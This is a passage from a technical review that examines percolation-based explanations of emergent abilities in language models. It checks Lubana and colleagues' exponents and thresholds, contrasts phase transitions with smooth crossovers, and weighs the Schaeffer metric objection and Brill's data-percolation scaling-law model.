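For the rank and top-K scores, Lubana and colleagues say that the "inflection points" coincide. They probably mean the bend where the curve starts to rise. Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve is steepest. On a logarithmic time axis, the share of connected pairs rises most steeply when the number of seen pairs is about $|K|$, so with this definition percolation would predict an exponent close to 1.

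### The unexplained exponent in unscrambling

Lubana and colleagues also located the start of the improvement directly for accuracy at unscrambling descriptive sentences. They plotted each curve against iterations on a logarithmic axis and fitted two connected straight lines, one to the plateau and one to the rise. The iteration where the lines meet scaled as the number of properties to the power 1.4. This agrees well with the exponent of 1.5 from data collapse, because the delays given by the two exponents differ by only 10% over the whole range of property counts.

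They used this method only for unscrambling because they found it hard to define a suitable fit for the other scores. So the percolation model doesn't predict the only exponent they estimated with a numerical fit.

The difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is a problem because both tasks depend on the same graph. Both are scored on networks trained on the same sentences, so the giant component forms at one moment in each run. If its formation determines when the type check improves, something else must determine when unscrambling improves. In the published version, Lubana and colleagues suggest that the network needs extra time to learn a circuit for unscrambling and that this time depends on the complexity of the language. That could explain a delay, but not why it has this exponent.

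The rank and top-K scores allow a partial explanation. Their exponent is 0.5 even in unscrambling, so the network may learn the classes on the same schedule in both tasks but learn to put words in the right places on a different one. To restore a short descriptive sentence, the network has to copy a rare descriptor from the scrambled input. Each descriptor becomes rarer in proportion to $|K|$, so if the network needed to see every descriptor a fixed number of times, the delay would have an exponent of 1. This is closer to the observed 1.5, but still too low.

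The exponent also depends on the number of entities, rising from 1.5 to about 2 when there are 1,800. Neither percolation nor the rarity of descriptors predicts this change. Lubana and colleagues mention it in the main text of the preprint as a sign that other mechanisms are involved, but the main text of the published version leaves it out.

Different exponents are also a problem for the claim that learning the type constraints causes unscrambling to improve. With 18,000 properties, unscrambling starts to improve slightly after the descriptive type check. If the starting point for unscrambling scales as $|K|^{1.5}$ and the one for the type check scales as $|K|^{0.5}$, the ratio between them is proportional to $|K|$. If unscrambling starts 1.5 times as late as the type check at 18,000 properties, it would start 3.2 times as late at 38,800, and it would start first with fewer than 12,000.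 Unscrambling improving before the type check would count against the claim, so languages with only a few thousand properties would be worth testing.

The captions of the loss curves add to the uncertainty. According to them, the second change of slope in unscrambling and conditional generation occurs between 1,000 and 7,000 iterations, depending on the number of properties, and coincides with when the type check starts to improve. The loss measures sentence likelihood, and a sevenfold delay matches the exponent of 2.0 for sentence likelihood in unscrambling. But the type check should be delayed only by a factor of 1.6, so the two starts cannot coincide in every language. The range also ends before the 10,000 iterations that the main text gives for the third phase. All three series have the same caption, word for word, so its numbers are probably rough.

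### How much the test can distinguish

The number of properties varies only by a factor of 2.6, which is a narrow range for measuring an exponent. If the researchers could locate the start of the improvement to within about 20% in each language, a power law fitted to the 16 points would give the exponent with a standard error of about 0.17. That precision seems realistic for a change of slope on a noisy curve. The experiment could then easily distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from 1.5, and probably from 0 or 1, but not reliably from 0.7.

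A range from 5,000 to 80,000 properties would be much more informative, because the predicted delay would be fourfold, compared with eightfold for an exponent of 0.75 and sixteenfold for an exponent of 1.

Other mechanisms can produce power laws. Zucchet and colleagues found power laws for the emergence of sparse attention that depend on the task, the architecture and the optimiser, and their results also held on a task in which the network recalls associations given earlier in its input. An exponent of 0.5 is more specific than a power law alone, but at the current precision of measurement it is still only weak evidence for one particular mechanism.

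The formula also implies two predictions that Lubana and colleagues do not test. First, the number of entities should have the same effect as the number of properties, so doubling it from 900 to 1,800 should delay the start of the improvement by a factor of 1.4. Second, dividing the same words into 2 classes instead of 10 should not move the start, because the total number of edges at the threshold does not depend on the number of classes. They trained networks in both settings, but report only how the start moves with $|K|$ within each series.

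### The threshold comes too early

At 32 descriptive sentences per iteration, the network reaches the threshold of 4,025 seen pairs at about iteration 127. The observed improvement starts after roughly 80 times as many iterations. Lubana and colleagues do not make this comparison, so these figures are a separate estimate based on their settings.

Adding a constant delay after the threshold would not make the prediction fit. The threshold moves from iteration 115 in the smallest language to 186 in the largest. If the network then needed another 10,000 iterations to use the graph, the point of emergence would move from 10,115 to 10,186, a difference too small to notice. To produce an exponent of 0.5, the delay must multiply the threshold time by about 80 in every language, and the percolation model does not explain why it would.

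One possible reason for the late start is that a single sighting of a pair is not enough for the network to remember it. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four sightings in their estimate of what memory alone could achieve. If an edge counts only after four sightings, the number of such edges follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. When the possible pairs have come up $\lambda$ times on average, the share with at least four sightings is

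$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right).$$

Of the 243,000 pairs that can occur in training, the threshold requires 4,025, or 1.66%. The equation gives this share at $\lambda = 0.96$. At that point, 38% of the pairs have never come up, 37% have come up once, 18% twice and nearly 6% three times. The network reaches it after $0.96 \times 243{,}000 / 32$, or about 7,300, iterations, which is much closer to the observed start.

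However, the predicted exponent changes too. Adding properties increases the number of possible pairs, so each pair comes up less often, and this matters more when the network must see the same pair several times. For small $\lambda$, the share of pairs with at least $R$ sightings is about $\lambda^R/R!$. The share needed for the threshold falls as $|K|^{-1/2}$, so the $\lambda$ at the threshold falls as $|K|^{-1/(2R)}$. The number of iterations is $\lambda$ times the number of possible pairs, divided by 32, and the number of possible pairs is proportional to $|K|$. The threshold time therefore grows as

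$$t_c \propto |K|^{\,1-\frac{1}{2R}}.$$

This gives an exponent of 0.5 for one sighting and 0.875 for four. The exact Poisson calculation over the range in the experiment gives slightly lower values:

| Sightings needed per pair | Threshold with 14,800 properties | With 18,000 | With 38,800 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 iterations | 127 | 186 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1,280 | 1,470 | 2,590 | 0.73 |
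| 3 | 3,420 | 4,010 | 7,470 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 6,170 | 7,280 | 13,970 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 9,320 | 11,050 | 21,590 | 0.87 |

So no row fits both observations. One sighting gives the reported exponent but a start far too early, while four or five sightings give about the right start but too high an exponent. If the improvement started at about 1,500 iterations, which may be consistent with the captions of the loss curves, two sightings would give the right start, but the exponent would still be 0.73.

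The estimate of 32 descriptive sentences per iteration is probably low. The printed grammar implies 0.67 descriptors per sentence, which would divide every time in the table by 2.7 and leave the exponents unchanged. Seeing each pair four times would then put the threshold at about 2,700 iterations. To match a start at 10,000 iterations, the network would need to see each pair more than four times, which would push the exponent even closer to 1.

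The speed of the improvement does not fit the percolation model either. With four sightings per pair, half of all valid pairs would be connected by about iteration 10,500, and about 90% by 16,000. A network that accepted only the connected pairs should pass the descriptive check most of the time, but the real networks pass only 30 to 35% of the time after 100,000 iterations. The formation of the giant component might still trigger the improvement, but a much slower process must control how it continues.

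A rough comparison with the verbs fits the model better. If the same formula applies to the 200 verbs, the threshold is about 424 pairs, 9.5 times fewer than for the descriptors. The relative type check does improve at about 1,000 iterations, about ten times earlier than the descriptive one. But this match doesn't show how many sightings a pair needs, because requiring four gives a similar ratio of about 12 if every valid verb-entity pair can occur in the text. The relative check also becomes nearly perfect almost at once, whereas a giant component would grow more gradually.

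### Measurements that would settle the conflict

The existing runs with 2 classes could already distinguish the one-sighting version from the four-sighting version. With one sighting, the threshold stays at about 126 iterations regardless of the number of classes. With four sightings, the threshold rises from about 7,300 iterations to 22,700, because each entity has five times as many possible partners and each pair comes up a fifth as often. This threefold delay should be visible even though random choice passes the check half the time with 2 classes.

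The researchers could also vary the number of different pairs separately from the length of training. In the experiments, 15% of the valid pairs can occur in the text, about 60 times the threshold of 0.25%, so every run passes the threshold if it lasts long enough. They could instead restrict one training text to 0.1% of the valid pairs, below the threshold, and another to 1%, above it. They could then train a network on each text until every pair in its text had appeared hundreds of times.

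In the 1% language, paths connect about 60% of all valid pairs, while in the 0.1% language they connect almost none beyond the seen pairs. If percolation is the cause, a network trained on the 1% language should learn to accept many unseen pairs, and one trained on the 0.1% language should never do so, however long it trains. The test would have to exclude descriptors that never occur in the text, since a network cannot learn about them. If the network trained on the 1% language failed until it had trained for thousands of iterations, the delay would be due to the number of updates or sightings, not a lack of connections.

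Finally, a program could record how many times each pair has appeared by each training checkpoint. The researchers could then calculate when the giant component appears for any required number of sightings, and compare that with when the improvement starts in the same run. This would avoid the assumptions about how many sentences are descriptive.

### Replications and later work

Lubana and colleagues' paper passed peer review and appeared as a poster at ICLR 2025. No independent replication of the exponent appears to have been published as of October 2026. The code is public, and repeating the base series would take 48 runs of about 12 hours each.

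*From Approximation to Emergence* includes the percolation model among its theories of emergence but adds no new measurements. It uses the word "cleaner" for a theory of in-context learning with linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in Transformers. The network in that theory has to solve linear-regression problems from examples in its input. In the limit where the sizes of the data and the problem grow together in fixed proportions, the theory predicts that the network memorises the training problems when they are few and generalises to new ones when they are diverse. This prediction comes from an analysis of the network itself, whereas the percolation model has to assume that the network follows the graph.

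Lubana and colleagues also cite a study by Pulkit Gopalani, Lubana and Wei Hu in which Transformers learn matrix completion abruptly. They use it as evidence that sudden improvements occur even when the score is continuous (here, mean squared error), not as a test of where the threshold lies. For future work, they propose looking for similar regularities in the training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and trying to predict when its abilities appear.

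## Phase transition or smooth crossover

Adding properties delays the point of emergence in free generation. This delay doesn't show that the network passes a critical point, because the position of a smooth crossover can also follow a power law. A phase transition and a smooth crossover differ in how the change sharpens and fluctuates as the system grows, but Lubana and colleagues don't report measuring either of these in their networks.

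### What a critical point requires

In an infinitely large random graph, the slope of the giant component's share of the nodes changes from 0 to 2 at a mean degree of 1, so no single smooth formula covers both sides. A singular point like this distinguishes a phase transition from a smooth crossover, however steep the crossover's curve.

The sizes of the smaller clusters also differ between a phase transition and a crossover. If a node is picked at random from outside the giant component, the average size of its component grows without limit as the mean degree approaches 1 from below, as in Huberman and Hogg's model. Above the threshold the average falls again, to about 11 at a mean degree of 1.1, because the giant component has absorbed the larger clusters. Lubana and colleagues derive this divergence for bipartite graphs and use it to locate their threshold. In a crossover the average may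 peak, but only at a finite value.

### How a finite graph rounds the corner

In a finite graph, the sharp corner at the threshold is rounded, and finite-size scaling describes how wide the rounding is. At a mean degree of $1+\varepsilon$, just above the threshold, the giant component contains a share of about $2\varepsilon$ of the nodes. But at the threshold itself, the largest component already has a share of about $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. The giant component stands out only once $2\varepsilon$ exceeds this share, so the rounding covers a range of roughly $n^{-1/3}$ around the threshold, which is 10% for a thousand nodes and 1% for a million. This range narrows as the graph grows, whereas a smooth crossover keeps the same relative width at every size.

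For one class of the artificial language, the relevant $n$ is close to the 90 entities rather than all 1,890 nodes, and $90^{-1/3}$ is about 0.22. The rounding sets in when a search through the graph starts to run out of new nodes, and it runs out of entities first. Each entity the search reaches is 1.1% of all entities, while its roughly 4.5 properties are only 0.25% of all properties.

This is the width in terms of the product that equals 1 at the threshold, the average number of new edges that one edge leads to two steps later. The product grows as the square of the number of seen pairs, so the width in seen pairs is half as large. That gives about 11%, or 45 pairs on either side of 402. (The scaling law leaves a constant factor open, so this is only a rough estimate.)

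By this estimate, raising the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 in the main series narrows the rounding by only about 3%, because the number of entities per class stays at 90. The main series therefore can't show whether the change sharpens with size. The other two series could in principle. In one, doubling the number of entities should narrow the rounding by a fifth. In the other, dividing the same words into 2 classes puts 450 entities in each and should narrow it by about 40%, while the threshold stays at the same number of seen pairs for the whole language.

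### A small chance of joining anyway

Percolation becomes a crossover, even in an infinite graph, if every node has a small independent chance of belonging to the main component without any path to it. Physicists call this a ghost field, because it acts like an invisible extra node with edges to a random few of the others. It does to percolation what an external magnetic field does to iron. If the chance is $h$, the equation for the main component's share becomes

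$$S = 1 - (1-h)\,e^{-cS}.$$

For any $h$ above zero, the solution is positive at every mean degree $c$ and changes smoothly:

| Mean degree | Share with $h = 0$ | Share with $h = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 80% |

Far above the threshold, the field makes almost no difference. At the threshold, the share is about $\sqrt{2h}$, so even a chance of one in ten thousand gives a share of 1.4%. The average size of the remaining clusters no longer diverges there, and with $h = 1\%$ it is only about 7. In a class of 90 entities, a field of up to about 2% would be undetectable, because the finite size of the graph smooths the transition just as much.

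A neural network has several possible sources of such a field, and the artificial language contains an obvious one. By about 1,000 iterations, the network is almost perfect at matching verbs with the subjects and objects that fit them. Because an entity's class limits which verbs it can appear with, the network could use verbs to sort entities into classes before learning anything about descriptors. It would then need to see a descriptor paired with only one entity to place it in the right class, whether or not the graph of descriptors had a giant component.

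In that extreme case there is no threshold. After 402 seen pairs in a class, about 20% of the properties have at least one edge, so the network could accept about 20% of the valid pairs when percolation predicts almost none. The share would grow steadily from the first seen pair, and the time to reach any given share would be proportional to the number of properties. That would give an exponent of 1, so the reported exponent of 0.5 is evidence against the extreme case. A weaker influence from the verbs would be much harder to rule out.

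### Too few inference steps

The path-following rule gives a true transition only if the network can follow paths of any length. For a network limited to $n$ propagation steps, Lubana and colleagues estimate how many properties an entity can reach, using the average degrees on the two sides. Dividing their estimate by the number of properties gives the share of valid pairs within reach,

$$p\left(\frac{p}{p_c}\right)^{2n},$$

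where $p$ is the density of seen pairs and $p_c$ the threshold. The formula holds only while the share is small, but it shows what happens at $p_c$, which is nothing special. With one step, the share grows as the cube of $p$ on both sides of the threshold.

For one class of the base setting, a rough calculation that also allows for overlapping paths gives these shares of valid pairs. The columns with limited steps include the seen pairs.

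| Multiple of the threshold | One step | Two steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 3 | 7% | 33% | 49% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 78% | 89% | 89% |

With one step, the network accepts half of the valid pairs only at about seven times the threshold. Larger graphs shift the one-step curve to a different number of seen pairs but don't make it sharper. On a logarithmic axis, the early part of the curve keeps the same shape.

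The threshold returns gradually as the number of steps increases. If the product that equals 1 at the threshold is 1.1, each step multiplies the number of entities within reach by 1.1, so three steps multiply it by only 1.33. The difference between just below and just above the threshold becomes clear only after about ten steps. So $n$ steps blur the threshold by roughly $1/n$. A network that could take three steps would blur it by about a third, more than the finite size of the graph does.

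The network in the experiments has two Transformer blocks, so it may perform only one or two steps each time it processes a sentence. Training might add more steps, because each update can make the internal representations of entities that share properties more similar, and later updates can build on that. Nobody has measured the effective number of steps.

A limit on the steps also changes the predicted exponent. The number of seen pairs needed to reach a fixed low share of valid pairs is proportional to

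$$(|E||K|)^{\frac{n+1}{2n+1}}.$$

The exponent is 2/3 for one step, 3/5 for two and 1/2 for unlimited steps. Over the range of properties in the experiment, the predicted delay is a factor of 1.9 for one step and 1.6 for unlimited steps. These factors are too close to tell apart reliably by matching curves by eye, so the observed delay is compatible with a crossover of this kind.

### What the learning curves look like

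Lubana and colleagues expect the descriptive type check to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations, because they describe the connected component beyond the threshold as growing approximately linearly with the logarithm of the number of edges. That description is roughly right for the share of connected pairs between three and ten times the threshold, but the share rises there at a rate of about 76 percentage points per tenfold increase in edges, while the network's score rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase in iterations. Finite-size rounding can't explain such a slow rise, since it affects only a band of about 11% around the threshold.

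A logarithmic time axis can also make a smooth curve look as if it had a corner. Consider the made-up formula

$$\text{score} = 10\% + 9\% \times \ln\left(1 + \frac{t}{10{,}000}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of iterations. It gives 11% at 1,000 iterations, 16% at 10,000 and 32% at 100,000, close to the reported scores. On a logarithmic axis, the curve looks like a plateau followed by a straight rise that starts near 10,000. On an ordinary axis, it rises fastest at the very beginning and then slows down. The formula has no critical point at any positive $t$. It isn't a theory of the network, but it shows that the reported shape doesn't require a phase transition.

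Lubana and colleagues fit two connected straight lines to unscrambling accuracy. This fit can't distinguish a phase transition from a smooth crossover either, because it assumes the curve has a corner and would return a breakpoint even for the smooth formula above.

The paper compares phases of learning with a substance changing between solid, liquid and gas. This analogy adds to the confusion over the word "discontinuous" in the paper's definition of emergence, because percolation has no jump like the one in density between liquid and gas. Whether this matters depends on what "emergence" should mean. Krakauer and colleagues list criticality as one of five conditions, only some of which need to hold, and don't require an abrupt change. A smooth crossover could meet their standard if it came with a simpler description of the system.

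### Tests that could decide

The most direct test would be to train networks on languages whose classes differ in size, in both entities and properties, and check whether the rise is sharper for larger classes. Going from 90 to 90,000 entities per class would make the rounding ten times narrower, but a network that could learn such a language would take far more compute to train. Lubana and colleagues state that percolation sharpens as the number of nodes increases, and they simulate it on graphs of the same size as their language, but they don't report whether the networks' learning curves sharpen. Their series with 2 classes is the best existing material for a first check.

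Differences between training runs provide another test. Near a percolation threshold, the size of the largest component varies a lot from one random graph to the next, so networks trained on different random sentences should differ most there. In the spreading-activation networks that Shrager, Hogg and Huberman simulated in 1987, the relative fluctuations peaked near the predicted transition. For the Transformers, Lubana and colleagues report only "some minimal variance across runs" in their preprint's captions. Three runs per setting are too few to measure this variance precisely, because a standard deviation estimated from three values has an error of about 50%.

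The peak would also be very small in the scores they use. At the threshold, the largest component of a class has about 20 of the 90 entities and 5% of the properties, so it connects only about 1% of the valid pairs. Differences between runs would therefore be about one percentage point for a single class, and smaller after averaging over ten classes. Measuring a score near 15% with 1,000 sampled sentences produces an error of about 1.1 points. Scoring each class separately would give 30 values from the existing three runs, and testing the network on many more pairs would reduce the sampling error. A peak alone wouldn't be enough to show percolation, because runs that merely start to improve at slightly different times also differ most where the curve is steepest. Percolation also predicts how the peak grows with the size of the class.

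The remaining test is data collapse with every exponent fixed in advance. If both the giant component's share of an ordinary random graph and the relative distance from the threshold are multiplied by $n^{1/3}$, the curves for all large graphs should coincide near the threshold. Lubana and colleagues fixed only the horizontal exponent in advance. Their argument also assumes that the order parameter has the same value at the transition in every system, but in percolation this value falls as the graph grows, from about 22% of the entities in a class of 90 to 13% in a class of 450. And a collapse that only aligns the starting points can't distinguish a transition from a crossover, because both can move by a power law.

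### The objection that the metric creates the jump

The doubts so far concern the learning curves of one small network. A broader objection is that the sudden improvements reported for large language models come from how researchers score them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a model's chance of getting each token right can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score seems to jump.

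Their argument starts from the loss per token, which they assume falls as a power law as models grow. The probability of a correct token is then $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is correct is the per-token probability raised to the power $L$. For an answer of five tokens, halving the loss repeatedly gives:

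| Loss per token | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

The share of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Small test sets make the effect look stronger. On a test with 200 questions, the model in the first row would almost certainly get none right, and a reader might conclude that it lacks the ability completely. Large gaps in size between models also make the change look more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

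They tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden improvement with model size disappeared. When they used more test questions, all the models scored above chance even when only exact answers counted. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier annotator had marked there appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced the second metric with the Brier score, which for a question with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of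 the right answer. The jumps disappeared there too. Finally, they used harsh metrics to produce apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

This is strong evidence that scoring can create the appearance of a jump and did so in prominent cases, but weaker evidence that no real jumps exist. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. Their conclusion also concerns models of different sizes on particular tasks, not the course of a single training run.

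The objection is also separate from the question of whether there is a critical point. Raising a smooth curve to the fifth power makes it steeper but keeps it smooth, so the result is a crossover, not a phase transition. The same operation on the giant component's share makes its early growth more gradual but leaves the singular point in place.

### The replies

In the published paper, Lubana and colleagues call the objection credible but "certainly not the complete story". Their main reply is that sudden improvements also occur in continuous scores. They point to the task losses in their own experiments, although these drop clearly only for the relative constraints. They also cite the study of matrix completion, a theory of in-context learning and the training of BERT, an earlier language model.

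They could have made a better argument for the descriptive type check. For a sentence with one descriptor, the average pass rate is the total probability that the network gives to valid descriptors, if it samples words according to its probabilities. This probability isn't raised to a power that depends on answer length, so the score can't exaggerate a smooth improvement as exact match does. The metric objection therefore has little force against this score, which is the one closest to the percolation model. But this score also rises gradually, and a smooth formula can match that rise.

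Lubana and colleagues also object to the assumption that each token's loss follows a power law. They point out that power laws describe the average over many tokens, while individual tokens can behave very differently. They cite later work by Schaeffer and others in which progress on the tokens that contain a task's answer can be discontinuous, and the task losses in their own experiments don't follow a power law either. They are right about individual tokens, but Schaeffer and colleagues had written that they used the power law only "for illustrative purposes", and their argument works with any smooth improvement per token. Refuting it for a given ability requires showing that the per-token improvement itself is abrupt. The large loss drop at about 1,000 iterations shows this for the relative constraints.

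Lubana and colleagues also argue that a metric should reflect progress on the task. If the correct sum is 21, token edit distance gives the answers 22 and 11 the same score because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer. The example is sound, but their formula doesn't match the metric. It averages the numerical differences between digits, which would give 0.5 for both answers, not the 1 that they state. Schaeffer and colleagues' approximation counts wrong tokens, which gives 1. More importantly, the flaw in this partial-credit metric doesn't show that exact match is a good metric, since a score based on numerical distance would respect the structure of addition and could still improve smoothly.

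Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value. The paper concludes that continuous metrics can't remove the tipping point. This contradicts the LaMDA result if that result is taken to apply generally. But the tipping point is a bend in a curve, which could be a smooth crossover, and ruling that out would require a series of systems of increasing size.

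### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The dispute remains unresolved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other metrics, citing modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and two translation tasks where the predicted smoothness does not appear. The survey also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence across BIG-Bench, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. The score varies by degree, so any cut-off between sudden and gradual is partly a matter of choice. For example, results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 44% get a score of 43, while five evenly spaced results get a score of 4.

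Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss the main issue of how simple components acquire an ability together. This may be a fair point about the word "emergence", but it doesn't help decide whether a particular learning curve has a critical point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

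Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a transition that the loss curve doesn't reveal. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict the characters of Shakespeare's plays. During training they tracked the length of the words it wrote, how many were correct and how varied its vocabulary was. They report that several of these measures change together early in training. The change appears on an ordinary time axis as well as on a logarithmic one, which can make gradual change look abrupt.

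But the metric objection applies again to counts of correct words, because a word is correct only if all its characters are. If the network's chance of getting each character right rises smoothly from 60% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 8% to 59%. That may be why the change appears in the word counts and not in the loss. Testing a single network also can't show whether the change sharpens as the system grows.

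## Other models that place a connectivity threshold in learning

In the entity–property model, training builds the graph, because every new sentence can add an edge. Other researchers look for the decisive connections in the structure of the data before training starts, in the steps of a chain of reasoning, or in a database of facts. Of these accounts, only Ari Brill's model of data uses percolation theory to calculate a threshold. Brill designed it to explain why the overall loss falls so smoothly, and it explains less about sudden abilities.

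### A lattice of possible inputs

The loss of a neural network usually falls along a power law as the network or its training set grows. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives such scaling laws from a graph whose nodes are all the possible inputs. They lie on a grid with $d$ dimensions, one for each independent way in which inputs can vary. Every input $x_i$ has a function $f_i$ that gives the right output for it. Two neighbouring inputs get an edge, which Brill calls a bond, if their functions agree on both of them:

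$$f_i(x_i) = f_j(x_i) \quad \text{and} \quad f_i(x_j) = f_j(x_j).$$

Two slightly different Python programs might share a bond because they require similar behaviour from a language model, while a program and a sonnet would not. Inputs connected by bonds form a cluster, and a network can learn one function for the whole cluster. The network has to memorise an input with no bonds.

The control parameter is $p$, the share of neighbouring pairs that have a bond. Brill assumes that bonds occur at random, because the format of an input (letters, pixels or token numbers) has little to do with the structure of the world it describes. This assumption excludes data whose format already contains the structure, such as the modular arithmetic equations used to study grokking.

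The value of $p$ is a property of the dataset and stays fixed during training. More training examples give the network more points from each cluster but add no bonds. Each dataset therefore lies on one side of the threshold, and learning does not take the network across it.

The threshold follows from the same kind of counting as in the bipartite graph, since paths in a grid with many dimensions rarely loop back. Each input has $2d$ neighbours, so a search that arrives from one of them finds an average of $p(2d-1)$ further bonds. This number is 1 at

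$$p_c = \frac{1}{2d-1}.$$

With 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.5%. Close to the threshold, the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$. The chance that a random input belongs to such a cluster therefore falls as $s^{-3/2}$, the exponent Newman and colleagues found for random graphs. The clusters are fractals with a dimension of 4, so a cluster with twice the radius has 16 times as many points. These exponents are the same for any grid with at least six dimensions.

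### Two sources of loss

Brill concludes that, at the threshold, the $k$-th largest cluster has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$. Learning a cluster reduces the loss in proportion to its size. If the training set has $\mathcal{D}$ examples, about $\mathcal{D}/k^2$ of them come from cluster $k$, so the training set covers roughly the $\sqrt{\mathcal{D}}$ largest clusters. That is 100 clusters for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million. The loss from the remaining clusters is proportional to the sum of $1/k^2$ over all higher $k$, which is about $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{D}}$, so halving this part of the loss takes four times as much data.

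The other part comes from clusters that the network has seen but not yet learned precisely. With $n$ examples from a cluster of dimension $D$, this error falls as $n^{-c/D}$. The constant $c$ is 2 for a method that predicts the same value throughout a small region, and at least 4 for a network that fits linear pieces, as ReLU networks do. When data are plentiful and network size limits performance, the same two sources of loss remain, but the network can allocate its capacity $N$ to the clusters where it reduces the loss most.

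Above the threshold, one giant cluster contains most of the data, so only the error within it matters. The predicted power laws are:

| Share of bonds | Shape of the data | Loss as data grow | Loss as capacity grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Separate clusters, none very large | Probably as at the threshold | Probably as at the threshold |
| At the threshold | Clusters of all sizes | The slower of $\mathcal{D}^{-1/2}$ and $\mathcal{D}^{-c/4}$ | The slower of $N^{-1}$ and $N^{-c/4}$ |
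| Just above | One giant cluster of dimension about 4 | $\mathcal{D}^{-c/4}$ | $N^{-c/4}$ |
| Far above | One cluster that fills the grid | $\mathcal{D}^{-c/d}$ | $N^{-c/d}$ |

The last row describes data that are almost impossible to learn. With $c = 4$ and 100 dimensions, the exponent is 0.04, so halving the loss would take about 34 million times as much data, compared with only twice as much just above the threshold.

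The main attraction of Brill's model is that it combines two earlier theories. Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn many separate skills, or quanta, whose usefulness follows a power law. These skills correspond to the clusters at or below the threshold. Sharma and Kaplan assumed that a network approximates a single smooth function on a low-dimensional surface, and this surface corresponds to the giant cluster. If Brill's derivation is right, percolation explains why the usefulness of skills follows a power law.

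### A problem with the ranking

The step that leads to $k^{-2}$ appears to contain a mistake. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters that are at least as large, but Brill uses the share of data points in those clusters, which falls as $s^{-1/2}$ with cluster size $s$. Counting the clusters gives $s^{-3/2}$, which makes the size of the cluster with rank $k$ proportional to $k^{-2/3}$.

If the size of the $k$-th largest cluster fell as $k^{-2}$, the largest cluster at the threshold would contain about 61% of all data points, and the ten largest about 94%. But at the threshold of a random graph with a million nodes, the largest component contains only about 1% of the nodes, and a grid with many dimensions has the same exponents. With the corrected ranking, the thousand largest clusters in a set of a billion points contain only about 1% of the data. A network that learned the clusters in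 order of size would barely reduce its loss, and the predicted power law would not appear.

Brill's simulations could not have shown this, because they use the same ranking. The program grows each cluster from a random starting point, which is more likely to lie in a large cluster than a small one. About one in 316 of the simulated clusters with at least 300 points has more than 30 million points, whereas the proportion among all such clusters on the grid would be about one in 32 million.

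The scaling laws might still hold if natural data follow the $k^{-2}$ ranking for some other reason. But then the exponent would be an assumption, as it was for Michaud and colleagues, and percolation would no longer explain it. The results for data above the threshold do not depend on the ranking.

### What the simulations tested

Brill generated 50 sets of clusters and gave every point a target value slightly different from the previous point's. A simple predictor estimated each unknown value from the nearest training point. After Brill fitted one scale factor for each cluster, usually between 1 and 20, the loss followed the predicted curves well. The experiment therefore supports the step from a given set of clusters to a scaling law.

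The simulation did not involve a neural network, and its predictor received the complete graph and the cluster of every point, both of which a real network would have to discover. The predictor also has $c = 2$, for which the losses from unseen clusters and imprecise learning have the same data exponent of 0.5, apart from a slowly changing logarithm. Simulations with other values of $c$ would distinguish the two sources of loss more clearly.

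For large language models, Brill compares the percolation model's predictions with the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues. The model predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28, and a later reanalysis gave 0.37. Halving the reducible part of the loss therefore takes about 12 times as much data by the first estimate and 6.5 times by the second, compared with the predicted four times. Brill's interpretation is that language models could still learn more efficiently, since the theory describes an ideal learner. That is possible, but then only a measured exponent above 0.5 would count against the theory.

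The prediction for network size is even less definite, because it depends on how capacity relates to the number of parameters, which Brill leaves open. The exponent is 1 if capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, but if capacity is proportional to the width of the network, the exponent is 0.387, close to the measured 0.35.

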